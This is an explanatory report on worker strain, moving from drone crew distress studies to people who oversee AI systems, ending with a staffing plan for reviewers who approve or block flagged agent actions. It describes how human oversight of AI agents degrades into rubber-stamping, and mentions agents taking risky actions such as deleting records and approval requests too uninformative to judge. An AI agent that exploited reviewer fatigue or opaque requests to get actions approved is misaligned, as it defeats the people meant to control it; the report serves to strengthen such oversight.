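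Combat was not among the top stressors either. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a related survey in which high stress was about as common among crews of the Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone, as among crews of the armed Predator and Reaper. It affected 44 percent of pilots and 48 percent of sensor operators on the Global Hawk, compared with 46 and 41 percent on the Predator and Reaper. The main causes included the "mind numbing" task of sustaining vigilance, along with hours, shifts and staffing.

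These rankings show what crews would like their commanders to change, but they are weak evidence about what causes the strain. Respondents to the 2012 survey were asked for only three stressors each, so a stressor that ranked fourth for everyone would not appear. Crews may also complain about a cancelled holiday but accept the watching as part of the job.

Statistical analysis of crews' answers has a similar limit. In 2012, high distress was more common among people who worked over 50 hours a week, worked evenings or nights, or had been in the job for more than two years. All the respondents operated drones, so the analysis could not estimate how distressed they would have been in another job. *Pandemic concerns, occupational stressors, burnout, and psychological distress* (2025), which models how worries about COVID-19 and stress at work may lead to burnout and distress among drone personnel,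 has the same limit.

Comparing the two surveys does not solve the problem. The share of crews with high distress fell from 20 to 11 percent, while the share working evenings or nights rose from 43 to 82 percent. If those shifts increase distress, as the 2012 analysis suggests, distress should have risen. The Air Force had assigned psychologists to some units and made some rosters more predictable, which may have helped. But researchers also switched from paper forms in 2010 to a website in 2012, and Chappelle and colleagues warn against reading much into the difference in results.

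The 2012 survey also measured burnout. About 20 percent of the crews reported high exhaustion and 11 percent high cynicism, but only 3 percent had little confidence in their effectiveness, according to *Assessment of occupational burnout in United States Air Force Predator/Reaper "drone" operators* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014). A job can evidently exhaust people who believe they do it well. This combination may be less common in posts where the watcher rarely finds anything.

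### A roster change that did not help

A 2006 study found more fatigue, exhaustion and burnout among the crews of one Predator squadron than among the crews of another aircraft in high demand. The squadron then changed its roster, but when researchers surveyed it again that December, the results were "essentially unchanged", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *To Sleep, Perchance To Dream*. Nearly half of the crew members were sleepy enough during the day to meet a diagnostic threshold.

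This could mean that the watching caused the fatigue. But the squadron had not fully adopted the recommended shift practices, partly because it was short of staff and partly because some crew members did not want them. The crews also had only months to recover. An auditor should check sleep logs to confirm that people slept more before concluding from a failed roster change that the task is at fault.

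### Drone pilots and pilots in the air

Drone pilots and pilots of ordinary aircraft in the Air Force have the same employer but different tasks. Psychiatric News (2013) describes a study of medical records for all 709 drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of ordinary aircraft who served from 2003 to 2011. After adjustment, the two groups did not differ significantly in rates of diagnosed mental health problems, including depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder.

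Time magazine reported that drone pilots had 60 percent more of these diagnoses before the researchers adjusted for age, deployments, time in service and earlier mental health problems. The gap may therefore have come mainly from differences between the people in the two jobs. But if some of the earlier problems began after pilots started flying drones, adjusting for them would hide part of the harm the job did.

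Medical records are also a poor measure of burnout because it is not a psychiatric diagnosis. Ouma and colleagues note that highly distressed drone operators were very unlikely to seek care because they feared for their careers. If pilots of ordinary aircraft are equally reluctant, the records understate the rates in both groups, but the comparison is still fair. *Mental Health Disorders, Behavioral Health Problems, Fatigue and Sleep Outcomes*, a later study by Kieffer and Stahlman of records from 2003 to 2019, found more sleep disorders among drone pilots, other drone crew and pilots of ordinary aircraft than in other Air Force occupations. Since pilots of ordinary aircraft were affected too, watching a screen cannot be the only cause.

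Some newer papers give a bleaker account of drone work. *Occupational health, risk factors, and protection among unmanned aerial vehicle operator*, a study from China, reports that drone operators have significantly more neurological and psychological symptoms than other pilots, and that 46 to 48 percent of Reaper and Global Hawk pilots had severe psychological symptoms. These percentages closely match the shares that reported high stress in the American survey, so someone may have mistaken stress for symptoms. An auditor should check the original survey question before using the figures as a benchmark.

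In another comparison within the Air Force, Chappelle and colleagues reported that 5 percent of drone crew members had high levels of post-traumatic symptoms in 2010, compared with 2 percent of non-combat staff at the same base. The two groups differed in their exposure to combat and probably in their shifts, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of watching either.

### Quitting, distress and burnout

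The evidence on pay is mostly about quitting, and the laboratory evidence is about how people feel after an hour or so. Burnout is a lasting condition, while distress at the end of a session may pass within hours, so neither kind of evidence can show whether watching causes burnout.

Whether distress turns into lasting exhaustion probably depends on recovery between shifts. Suppose each shift adds one point of fatigue, and the time off afterwards removes a fixed share of the total. If time off removes 80 percent, fatigue at the end of a shift settles at 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25 points, and the worker starts the next shift with 0.25. If it removes only 30 percent, fatigue settles at 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3 points, and the worker starts with about 2.3. The watching is equally tiring in both cases, but the worker with poor recovery eventually starts each shift more tired than the other finishes.

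This model is simplified, but it shows why there may be no single answer to how much of the exhaustion comes from the task, because the task determines how much fatigue each shift adds and the roster determines how much of it remains by the next shift. Improving either would help, and a tiring task does the most harm on a bad roster. Employers can tell which needs more attention by asking people to rate their fatigue at the start and end of each shift. A large rise during the shift suggests a problem with the work, and a high score at the start suggests poor recovery.

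### Who stays in the job

Survivor bias can make a harmful task look harmless, because people who cannot stand monotony may leave before anyone surveys them.

Military crews are useful to study because they can't simply resign when they dislike a posting. In the 2012 survey, crew members who had been in the post for more than two years had about 1.6 times the odds of high distress. This result, like the one for longer-serving European airport screeners, counts against the idea that mainly tolerant people stay, but it does not show that the harm builds up over time.

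A pay rise can also look harmful because it changes who stays. Suppose that of 100 watchers, 30 become exhausted and score 4.0 on a five-point exhaustion scale, while the other 70 score 2.5. At low pay, 20 of the exhausted watchers leave, and those who remain average 2.69. At higher pay, only five leave, and the average is 2.89. A manager who compares the averages might conclude that the raise made watchers more exhausted, when it only kept more of the exhausted ones in the job.

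### Using an employer's own data

An employer with several kinds of shift staff can roughly estimate, without an experiment, how much of their exhaustion comes from the task. The table gives invented exhaustion scores for four groups at one site, all on similar pay.

| | Day shifts only | Rotating shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Other work | 2.6 | 3.1 |

Watchers score 0.1 higher than other staff on day shifts and 0.3 higher on rotating shifts. Watchers on rotating shifts score 0.7 higher than watchers on days, and the same difference among other staff is 0.5. Changing the roster is therefore more promising at this site than changing the watching task, especially for watchers. If the employer had compared only watchers on rotating shifts with office staff on days, it would have found a gap of 0.8 and might have attributed all of it to the watching.

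These comparisons are reliable only to the extent that the groups are otherwise similar. People who choose nights for the extra pay may differ from those who avoid them, and managers may move exhausted watchers into other work, which would make watching look less harmful. The auditor should check who has moved between the groups and why. With small teams, differences of 0.1 to 0.3 could also easily be due to chance.

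### A study that would settle the question

A convincing study would randomly assign people to watch or to do more active work, with the same pay, shifts and supervisors. Random assignment would prevent people who like quiet jobs from choosing the watching group. The study would survey everyone throughout, including people who quit, and count each person in the group they were first assigned to.

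A study that rotated everyone between the two kinds of work every few weeks would need fewer participants, because each person could be compared with themselves. This would work well for measuring distress after a shift. A study of burnout should probably keep people in one kind of work for at least six months, because exhaustion from a period of watching could carry over into the next period of active work.

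Testing Hancock's theory against that of Warm and colleagues requires two groups of watchers. People in the first group can pause whenever they like. Each person in the second group is paired with someone in the first and must take the pauses that their partner chose the day before. Both groups therefore do the same amount of watching and get the same rest, but only the first has a choice. If the first group is less distressed, Hancock is right that compulsion matters. If both groups are equally distressed, and more so than the people doing active work, the result would favour Warm and colleagues.

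To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, the study would need about 64 people in each group, or 192 in all. To detect a difference as small as the one between active-duty and reserve drone crews, it would need about 90 in each. Few control rooms have that many staff, but a big airport has enough screeners. They already alternate between X-ray images and other tasks, so managers would mainly have to change how long each person spends on each task.

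Two studies of screeners come fairly close to isolating the effect of watching. The four-month airport trial measured distress but varied only the length of the sessions, so it had no comparison group that did not watch. The comparison of checkpoints and remote rooms followed the same people in both places but did not measure strain. Adding a few questions about fatigue to such a comparison would take little effort, but the answers would show the effect of the room rather than of the watching.

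The Air Force could also run such a study, because it already decides who flies drones and who does other work. SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare* reports that the US defence act for fiscal 2026 orders a study of mental health, including burnout, among drone crews and intelligence staff. The order focuses on the effects of attacking people from a distance. To learn about the effects of watching as well, the researchers would need to include staff who work the same shifts but neither watch video nor take part in attacks, such as night-shift aircraft mechanics.

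## What is known about strain among people who oversee AI systems

Researchers have studied screeners and air traffic controllers for decades, but people who oversee AI systems are a new workforce. Most of the evidence on them comes from office workers who check AI output as part of another job. An employer who creates a job that consists only of oversight has to judge how much of that evidence applies.

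### Four oversight jobs

Some overseers review a system's decisions about people, such as whether to grant a benefit. Others supervise several AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) and check their output. Approvers allow or block an agent's actions one at a time, before they take effect. Incident staff watch for failures in systems already in use. One person may do two of these jobs in a day. The comparisons below are a matter of judgement.

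| Job | What fills the shift | Likelier problem | Similar older job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer of decisions | A queue of cases | Overload | X-ray screener |
| Supervisor of several agents | Setting tasks, checking results, switching between them | Overload | CCTV operator with many cameras |
| Approver of actions | Requests for permission, nearly all harmless | Overload, or approving out of habit | X-ray screener |
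| Incident staff | Little, until something fails | Underload, then an alarm flood | Plant operator at night |

Content moderators have some of the worst conditions among reviewers. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes subcontracted moderators who have seconds to judge each item that software has flagged, including graphic violence and child abuse, and who often get no counselling. Such material would distress people whether or not software had flagged it, so moderators' distress is a poor guide to the strain of checking automated loan decisions.

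Approving an AI agent's work can be tiring even when the material is harmless. In a comment on *AI Brain Fry*, an article in the newsletter The Work Forward, someone who runs an autonomous agent describes reviewing 3,000 tasks for approval in a few months. The commenter reports no longer making good decisions while reviewing a fourteenth product at 11 pm, and eventually slowed the agent to a manageable pace. This is a single anecdote, and the late hour may explain the poor decisions as much as the approval work does.

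### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets oversight duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the companies that develop a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The design must let overseers understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. It must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since urging people to be especially attentive had no effect in Mackworth's vigilance experiments.

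Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The Act's two main oversight articles don't set a number of people anywhere else.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that deployers, the organisations that use a system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the July 2026 text, has the same wording. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. It does not limit the hours an overseer works, the cases they review or the systems they watch. Nor does it specify whether "support" includes enough colleagues and breaks, though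 one could argue that it does. General limits on working time still apply, because the article leaves an employer's other legal duties in place.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. This amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. They may never cover many jobs watching AI agents, since an agent that writes a company's software, for example, would not usually count as high-risk.

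Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone. A company can't avoid the restriction by adding a person who merely signs. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD), quotes European guidelines saying that a decision still counts as fully automated if someone routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result.

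This gives employers an indirect reason to limit workload. A reviewer with 400 cases in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, even without breaks. If a proper check takes five minutes, the employer would struggle to show that the review was meaningful. The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation when the AI amendments took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

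Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that both laws neglect the quality of oversight. The EDPS's guidance for EU institutions, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), goes further. It includes a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight, and "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. But the checklist is voluntary and gives no numbers, so an institution could set the maximum at 400 cases and still meet the workload item.

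### The "brain fry" survey

The most widely reported figures on strain among people who oversee AI come from a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. Researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside published it in *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) defines brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. People described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, slower decisions and headaches.

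Fourteen percent of the respondents who used AI said they had experienced "AI brain fry". The table gives the main comparisons reported in The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*, The Work Forward, and Rogelberg's *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (2026).

| Group | Compared with other workers |
|---|---|
| Work with AI that needs a lot of oversight | 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue, 19% more information overload |
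| Have had brain fry | 34% intend to quit, against 25%; 33% more decision fatigue; 39% more major errors |
| Use AI to replace repetitive tasks | 15% lower burnout scores |
| Have managers who answer questions about AI | 15% less mental fatigue |
| Believe their employer values work-life balance | 28% less fatigue |

Rogelberg's example of high oversight is reading and interpreting text that a language model has written, as opposed to letting an agent complete administrative tasks. This work differs from waiting for a rare failure, so the survey's results apply best to reviewers and to people who supervise several agents.

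The finding on repetitive tasks is encouraging for office workers but may not apply to full-time overseers. A claims handler who lets software draft routine letters gains time for more interesting work, but someone hired only to check those letters has no separate tedious task to hand over. It is also uncertain whether offloading reduces brain fry. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) suggests that it can, but The Decoder reports the 15 percent reduction as one in burnout. The researchers treat the two as separate conditions, describing burnout as chronic and emotional and brain fry as an acute overload of attention and memory.

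### How far to trust the survey

The survey asked whether people had *ever* experienced brain fry, so a single episode was enough for a yes. The question also named AI as the cause, so respondents had to judge whether their tiredness came from the tools, a deadline or a poor night's sleep. The Work Forward says that brain fry affects 14 percent of US workers, but the figure covers only respondents at large companies who used AI.

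Rates varied widely between jobs. ITPro reports 26 percent for marketing, 19 percent for human resources, 18 percent for software engineering and 9 percent for management, and The Decoder reports 6 percent for legal staff. According to The Work Forward, Bedard attributes marketing's higher rate to quality being more subjective there, which makes it harder to know when something is finished. If she is right, clear criteria for approval might relieve reviewers as much as a smaller queue would. An employer could test this by giving the criteria to some teams first.

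Everything in the survey is self-reported and comes from one point in time, so respondents' moods could account for some of the links. A single survey cannot support the claim in BCG's summary that brain fry "can increase" errors and intention to quit. The 39 percent rise in major errors is especially doubtful, because nobody compared the answers with a record of actual errors.

The percentages also depend on how the researchers numbered the answers. Suppose people whose work needs little oversight rate their mental effort at 3.0 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. A 14 percent rise takes the average to 3.42. If the same answers were numbered from 0 to 4, the average would go from 2.0 to 2.42, a rise of 21 percent. So an employer should not compare the 14 percent for effort with the 19 percent for information overload, or with a percentage from its own questionnaire.

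Intention to quit is easier to interpret. If all 1,488 respondents used AI, about 208 had experienced brain fry, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the nine-point gap between them and the other respondents runs from about 2 to 16 points. The gap is probably real, but brain fry accounts for little of the overall intention to quit. Of every 100 AI users, about 26 intend to quit, and only five of those have had brain fry. Even if brain fry caused the whole gap, eliminating brain fry would reduce the 26 to 25. The effect could be larger in a team of full-time overseers if most of them experienced brain fry.

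Self-reported productivity was highest among people who used three AI tools at once, and lower among those who used four or more. The Work Forward applies this finding to agents, saying that adverse effects begin at three. But the number of tools a person uses doesn't show how many agents they oversee, since one dashboard might control 20 agents and a worker with four chat programs open might have none. People who use many tools may also have more complicated work, which could lower their productivity. The figure of three is too uncertain to use as a staffing limit.

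BCG also advises companies on adopting AI, as The Decoder points out, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that good management can solve the problem. The data may still be right, but someone without that interest should repeat the survey. Brain fry is also a new concept, and it is unclear how it differs from the fatigue of any demanding screen work. A researcher could test this by asking the same people to rate their fatigue after equally long sessions of checking work by AI and by colleagues.

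### Eight months inside one company

A field study from the University of California, Berkeley gives a better idea of how the strain might build up. Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student, spent eight months observing a 200-person US technology company and conducted more than 40 interviews. She and her co-author, Aruna Ranganathan, found that AI tools intensified work. In an interview with Counts, Ye describes three ways this happened. People took on tasks that someone else would once have done. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so they lost their natural pauses. They also kept several pieces of work going at once, and some ran multiple agents in the background during meetings.

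Nobody forced the workers to do more, but expectations rose as they did, and they told the researchers that seeing colleagues produce more put implicit pressure on them (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect*). In Hancock's theory, watching is stressful because people are compelled to do it. Ye's findings suggest that people who are formally free to stop can still become overstretched, so a rule that lets overseers pause when they like may not be enough. A fixed break during which the AI agents also stop would be safer, because no work would pile up.

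The employees also said they felt momentum while prompting and experimenting, but when they looked back on the job as a whole, they felt busier and less able to disconnect. A fatigue question after each task could miss this problem, so an employer should also ask about the past month.

Rogelberg reports that the AI tools in Ye's study led to more burnout and made the workplace less efficient in the long run. Ye only warns that the pattern can become hard to sustain, impair judgement and increase errors. Her research was still in progress and had no comparison company, and the employees were ordinary AI users rather than people assigned to oversee a system.

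### Surveys of burnout among AI users

In *AI Fatigue and Mental Health Implications*, Sosiński and Piasecka (2026) reviewed research on doctors, technology staff, factory workers and others. They covered 22 studies according to the abstract and 30 according to the main text. They conclude that AI often adds work, such as monitoring the system and verifying its output, and that training and support from managers reduce the strain. Most of the studies were surveys taken at a single point in time.

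Jiang and colleagues' survey of 683 technology professionals aged 21 to 35 has the result most relevant to quitting. Heavier users of generative AI reported more stress from technology, people with more of this stress reported more burnout, and people with more burnout were more inclined to leave. The three links had standardised strengths of 0.36, 0.53 and 0.49, which multiply to about 0.094 for the whole chain from AI use to wanting to leave.

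This chain accounted for 67 percent of the total association between AI use and intention to leave. The total association must therefore be about 0.14, which corresponds to only about 2 percent of the variation in people's intention to leave (0.14²). The order of the chain is also an assumption, because people who are already burnt out may find new technology more stressful.

Cynthia and colleagues surveyed 257 employees in Indonesia and found no direct link between AI use and harm to health. People who used AI more reported heavier workloads (0.49), and people with heavier workloads reported more harm (0.82). The second link is so strong that the questions about workload and harm may partly measure the same thing. If the result is right, employers can protect overseers by controlling how much work the AI system creates for them.

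The review also reports that working more than 50 hours a week multiplied the odds of AI-related burnout by 4.87, but this figure should not guide decisions yet. It comes from a preprint on 200 professionals. The preprint's first author appears in the reference list as "DES-1221-Pdf-Dumps", which looks like spam or a database error. The same preprint is the source for the claim that a pilot programme cut stress by 25 percent. Long hours probably do contribute to burnout, as they did to distress among drone crews, but the size of the effect needs a better source.

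*From Gains to Strains* (2025) applies the job demands-resources model to software developers who use generative AI. Burnout was higher among developers with greater demands (0.40) and lower among those with more resources (−0.36) or a more favourable view of AI (−0.25). Some developers complained that management imposed the tools and that fixing the tools' output took more time. Freedom to decide when and how to use AI seemed to protect people. Assigned overseers usually have less of this freedom because they cannot choose to ignore the system for a day.

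### Approving without checking

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how "oversight saturation" could turn reviewers into rubber stamps who approve everything. Agents produce work faster than people can examine it, repeated requests for approval wear down scrutiny, and review becomes a reflex, after which the reviewer may disengage. This sequence is plausible, but the paper is a framework for managing risk, so it does not show how many approvals it takes for this to happen.

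Real cases of rubber-stamping often have causes other than fatigue. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to decide how much help unemployed people should get. Advisers could override it, but EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads and little training, and that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff sent automated debt notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

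People may also follow a system because they trust it. EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. Fifty images are far fewer than a reviewer might see in a week, so people can probably defer to a system long before the job wears them out.

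A high rate of agreement does not prove that reviewers have stopped checking. Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases. If the system was wrong in 5 percent of cases, perfect reviewers would also have agreed with it 95 percent of the time. If it was wrong in 20 percent, the officers corrected at most a quarter of its errors. To tell which is happening, an employer has to find out how often the system is wrong, for example by having a second team examine a random sample of cases without seeing the first decisions.

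*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for changes in how often a reviewer accepts the output as fatigue sets in. This could work in a busy queue. An employer would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the override rate from 5 percent in the first half of a shift to 3 percent in the second with about 1,500 decisions from each half, which a reviewer who handles 200 cases a shift would make in 15 shifts. The software should assign cases in random order, because easier cases late in the shift would also lower the override rate.

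Acceptance rates alone cannot measure strain. A reviewer who approves everything may be less tired than one who checks every case, so an employer who looks only at fatigue scores could end up rewarding reviewers for approving everything. Employers need to use fatigue questions together with planted errors, which the EDPS checklist also recommends.

### Too many outputs or too few failures

Nearly all of this research concerns people with too much to check. The question about brain fry is worded in terms of "excessive" use or oversight, so someone who spent a night watching normal readings for incidents would probably answer no, even after struggling to stay awake. The 14 percent figure is therefore little help in judging the strain of having too little to do. The best evidence on that strain still comes from plant operators, air traffic controllers and safety drivers.

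People with too many outputs to review need fewer cases, more time for each, and protection from other duties, while people waiting for a rare failure may need something else to do. Under the EDPS checklist, employers should not give operators other tasks during oversight. This makes sense for a reviewer with a full queue, but for incident staff on a quiet night it would remove the kind of activity that operators at the Paks nuclear plant said kept them awake.

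Simulated failures suit both incident staff and reviewers better. The EDPS recommends exercises like inserting fake weapons into airport X-ray images. They break up the waiting for incident staff and show whether a full queue is making reviewers' checks worse, though each one also adds a case to the reviewers' queue.

Rotation also needs care. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes moving people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI, and sharing long-running oversight among several people. A reviewer gets little rest by moving from one queue to another, but swapping with a colleague on incident watch might relieve the strain of both the busy queue and the quiet watch. None of the surveys tested such a swap. An employer who tries it should check whether people coming from a busy queue treat the watch as a break and stop monitoring.

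Many oversight jobs will alternate between too little work and too much. An agent may run for days without trouble and then make the same mistake in hundreds of records, each of which somebody must check. As in a process plant, the average workload would hide both extremes, so the employer should record them separately.

### Missing turnover figures

The BCG survey, the Berkeley study, and Sosiński and Piasecka's review give no turnover rate for any of the four oversight jobs. The BCG survey and Jiang and colleagues measured only whether people intended to leave, which is a weak substitute for data on departures. A quarter of the BCG respondents without brain fry also said they intended to quit, and the survey did not follow them to see how many quit.

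The evidence on actual departures is much weaker. Gabriella Kellerman, who co-wrote the BCG article, told The Work Forward, a newsletter whose writer is a senior adviser to BCG, that she had heard about a lot of turnover among heavy AI users. Heavy users may also be leaving because other companies offer them more money. The newsletter also cites research at Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, in which the top AI users were "twice as likely to quit", but it is unclear from the newsletter whether they had left or only said they might.

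An employer's own records may also fail to show whether oversight work causes strain. A benefits officer who spends half the week reviewing automated decisions is listed only as a benefits officer, and an engineer who takes turns on incident watch is listed only as an engineer. The employer should therefore record how many hours of oversight each person does, and compare departures between people in the same grade who do a lot of oversight and those who do little. It should also count requests to come off the oversight rota.

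## Staffing a post that watches AI systems, with a worked plan

Employers have no turnover figures for AI oversight jobs, so they have to plan with numbers from older occupations. The example here is an invented company whose AI agents work day and night on its software and customer accounts. When an agent tries to do something risky, such as deleting records or paying a new supplier, monitoring software holds the action and flags it for a reviewer to allow or block. The company expects 600 flags per eight-hour shift and guesses that each takes two minutes to check.

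### Step 1: the load

Six hundred flags at two minutes each take 1,200 minutes. A shift is 480 minutes, so the work would keep 2.5 people busy for the whole shift. With three seats, meaning screens that always have someone at them, reviewers would be busy 83 percent of the time, and with four, 62.5 percent.

Four is the better choice. APCO's *Staffing Workbook* (2005), written for US emergency call centres, suggests keeping staff busy 60 to 70 percent of the time in small centres and about 80 percent in large ones. Staff get bored if they have much less to do, and more of them quit if they are regularly busy more than 90 percent of the time. A centre whose staff are always busy also cannot respond to an emergency.

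| Flags per shift | Minutes per flag | People busy every minute | Seats, if busy at most 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1,200 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 600 | 5 | 6.3 | 8 |
| 600 | 20 | 25 | 32 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.008 | 1 |

The two-minute guess affects staffing as much as the number of flags does. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) models security operations centres, where analysts investigate signs of attacks on an organisation's computers. It assumes 10, 30 or 60 minutes of work per alert, depending on severity, and an average of about 20 minutes for its mix of alerts. These figures are estimates from experience, and judging one command should be quicker than investigating an intrusion. The company should still time reviewers on flags with known answers before it hires anyone.

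The plan also has to allow for bursts. Four reviewers can check 120 flags an hour, and 75 normally arrive. If an agent repeats one mistake and adds 300 flags within an hour, 255 will be left after that hour, and clearing them will take almost six more hours because normal flags keep arriving. As with alarm floods in process plants, grouping repeated flags would help more than adding a reviewer. The agent should stay paused until someone has dealt with them.

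### Step 2: cover

A seat that is never empty needs 168 hours of cover a week. In APCO's example, a full-time employee is paid for 2,080 hours a year but spends 1,680 of them at the console, about 32 a week, after holidays, sickness and breaks. One seat needs about 5.3 people (168/32 = 5.25), and four seats need 21. The example doesn't subtract time for training or meetings, so the real number is a little higher.

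Reviewers also need time away from the queue. Under the European pattern for X-ray screeners, 20 minutes at the screen are followed by ten on other tasks. Filling four seats this way takes six people on duty at once and 31.5 in total. With 40 minutes at the screen and ten away, the total falls to about 26. The screening trials suggest that longer stints are safest when the queue is short, so the company should start with the 20-minute pattern. Reviewers can use the other ten minutes to check actions the software did not flag, or to re-examine past decisions and improve the rules, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends.

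A quiet post, by contrast, gets two flags a shift, which take four minutes in total to review. Staffing one seat still takes 5.25 people. If reviewers spend half of each shift on other work away from the screen, the number doubles to 10.5. If they also watch in pairs, because evidence from ship bridges suggests not leaving one person alone at night, it doubles again to 21. That is as many people as the four busy seats needed without time away from the queue.

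An audible alarm for each flag would remove one of these doublings, because reviewers could do other work at the seat and stop when the alarm sounds, as plant operators do. Pausing the agents from 11 pm to 7 am would reduce the cover needed from 168 to 112 hours a week, which takes 3.5 people per seat. It would also avoid the sleep problems that air traffic controllers have, which no change to the screen can fix. If the agents must run all night, reviewers should have at least 12 hours off before a night shift.

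### Step 3: turnover

The plan so far includes only qualified reviewers. Suppose recruits need five months' training, about as much as US airport screeners need. If the company replaces people as soon as they leave and recruits stay at least until they qualify, the share of posts filled by trainees is the annual turnover rate multiplied by 5/12.

| Annual turnover | Where the figure comes from | Posts filled by trainees | Total posts needed for 31.5 qualified reviewers |
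|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | Full-time federal airport screeners | 5% | 33 |
| 20% | Planning assumption | 8% | 34 |
| 40% | Estimate for early-career security analysts | 17% | 38 |
| 126% | Screeners at large US airports, 1998–99 | 52.5% | 66 |

At 20 percent turnover, APCO's formula would give 38 posts instead of 34, because it adds the whole turnover rate to the headcount. That would be right only if each replacement took a full year to become useful.

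Security analysts may be the best guide to the turnover of AI reviewers, because both judge alerts from software and could take similar jobs elsewhere. Casoria and colleagues cite a figure that 70 percent of analysts with less than five years' experience leave within three years. If the chance of leaving is constant, that is turnover of about 40 percent a year. The figure is second-hand, and it is probably too high for a settled team because it excludes experienced staff. Turnover at US emergency call centres averaged 17 percent in APCO's survey.

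In that survey, the best predictor of low turnover was having every authorised post filled. Vacancies may drive people out by increasing their workload, but a centre that people like working in is also easier to keep fully staffed. Either way, the company should recruit before people leave, because otherwise each departure leaves a post empty for at least five months.

### Step 4: pay, grade, authority and blame

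Casoria and colleagues put the cost of an entry-level US security analyst at about $59 an hour, including benefits. At that rate, 34 reviewers cost about $4.2 million a year, or $6.40 per flag. The quiet post needs 23 people, including trainees, and costs about $2.8 million a year, or roughly $1,300 per flag. However, these people also do other work for the company for half of each shift.

A 10 percent pay rise that cut turnover from 40 to 20 percent would pay for itself even before counting savings on recruitment, because the company would need 34 people instead of 38. But 10 percent might not be enough, since the large fall in turnover among San Francisco's screeners followed a 55 percent rise. The company should compare its pay with what reviewers could earn in other jobs nearby, including security jobs.

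Pay may not be enough to attract good reviewers if the job offers no career progression. Business Today's *The most underrated AI investment*, an opinion article, argues that reviewer jobs attract few good candidates because people see little career value in them. It suggests giving reviewers a route into AI governance, risk and product jobs. Reviewers should also have the same grade as the staff whose agents they check, or they may find it hard to overrule those staff.

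Research on security analysts supports this. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) links their burnout and departures to long hours, little autonomy and lack of recognition. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reviews earlier studies that attribute burnout to workload, weak support from managers and false alarms. But it also cites one in which analysts did not consider false alarms a primary issue and complained more about managers' focus on metrics. Reducing false alarms alone could therefore leave a major grievance in place.

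Reviewers also need the power to stop an agent without asking permission. TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* quotes the consultant Dan Leiva, who says nobody will press the red button if the company penalises people for pressing it. The company should write down that a reasonable stop never counts against a reviewer, even if it was unnecessary and lost a day's work. Reviewers should not have approval targets or report to a manager who gains when they approve more.

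Reviewers need protection from blame just as much when they let something through. Like the Chinese safety drivers, AI reviewers could take the blame for mistakes they had no fair chance to prevent, because a flag may not contain enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of them, including 31 in which the approval request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script can look routine no matter what code the script contains. If the company does not show reviewers what an action will change, it should accept responsibility for the result.

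### Step 5: what to measure

The most useful test of a review post is planted errors, in this case fake flags for harmful actions. Each of the six reviewers on duty checks about 100 flags a shift, so if 2 percent are planted, each reviewer sees about two a shift. In X-ray screening, it took about 100 fake threats to get a reasonably reliable score for one screener. At two a shift, that would take 50 shifts here, or about 12 weeks.

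Planted errors also make the approval rate easier to interpret. If 2 percent of flags are planted errors, a reviewer who approves more than 98 percent of flags has missed at least one.

The signs of failure in the table each have a possible innocent explanation, so the company should check before it acts.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate near 100% | The agents rarely make mistakes | Compare with the share of planted errors caught |
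| Review times fall | Reviewers have learned the routine cases | See whether they catch fewer planted errors as they get faster |
| Reviewers approve whole classes of action in advance | Those actions are harmless | Have an outsider look for harmful actions the rule would allow |
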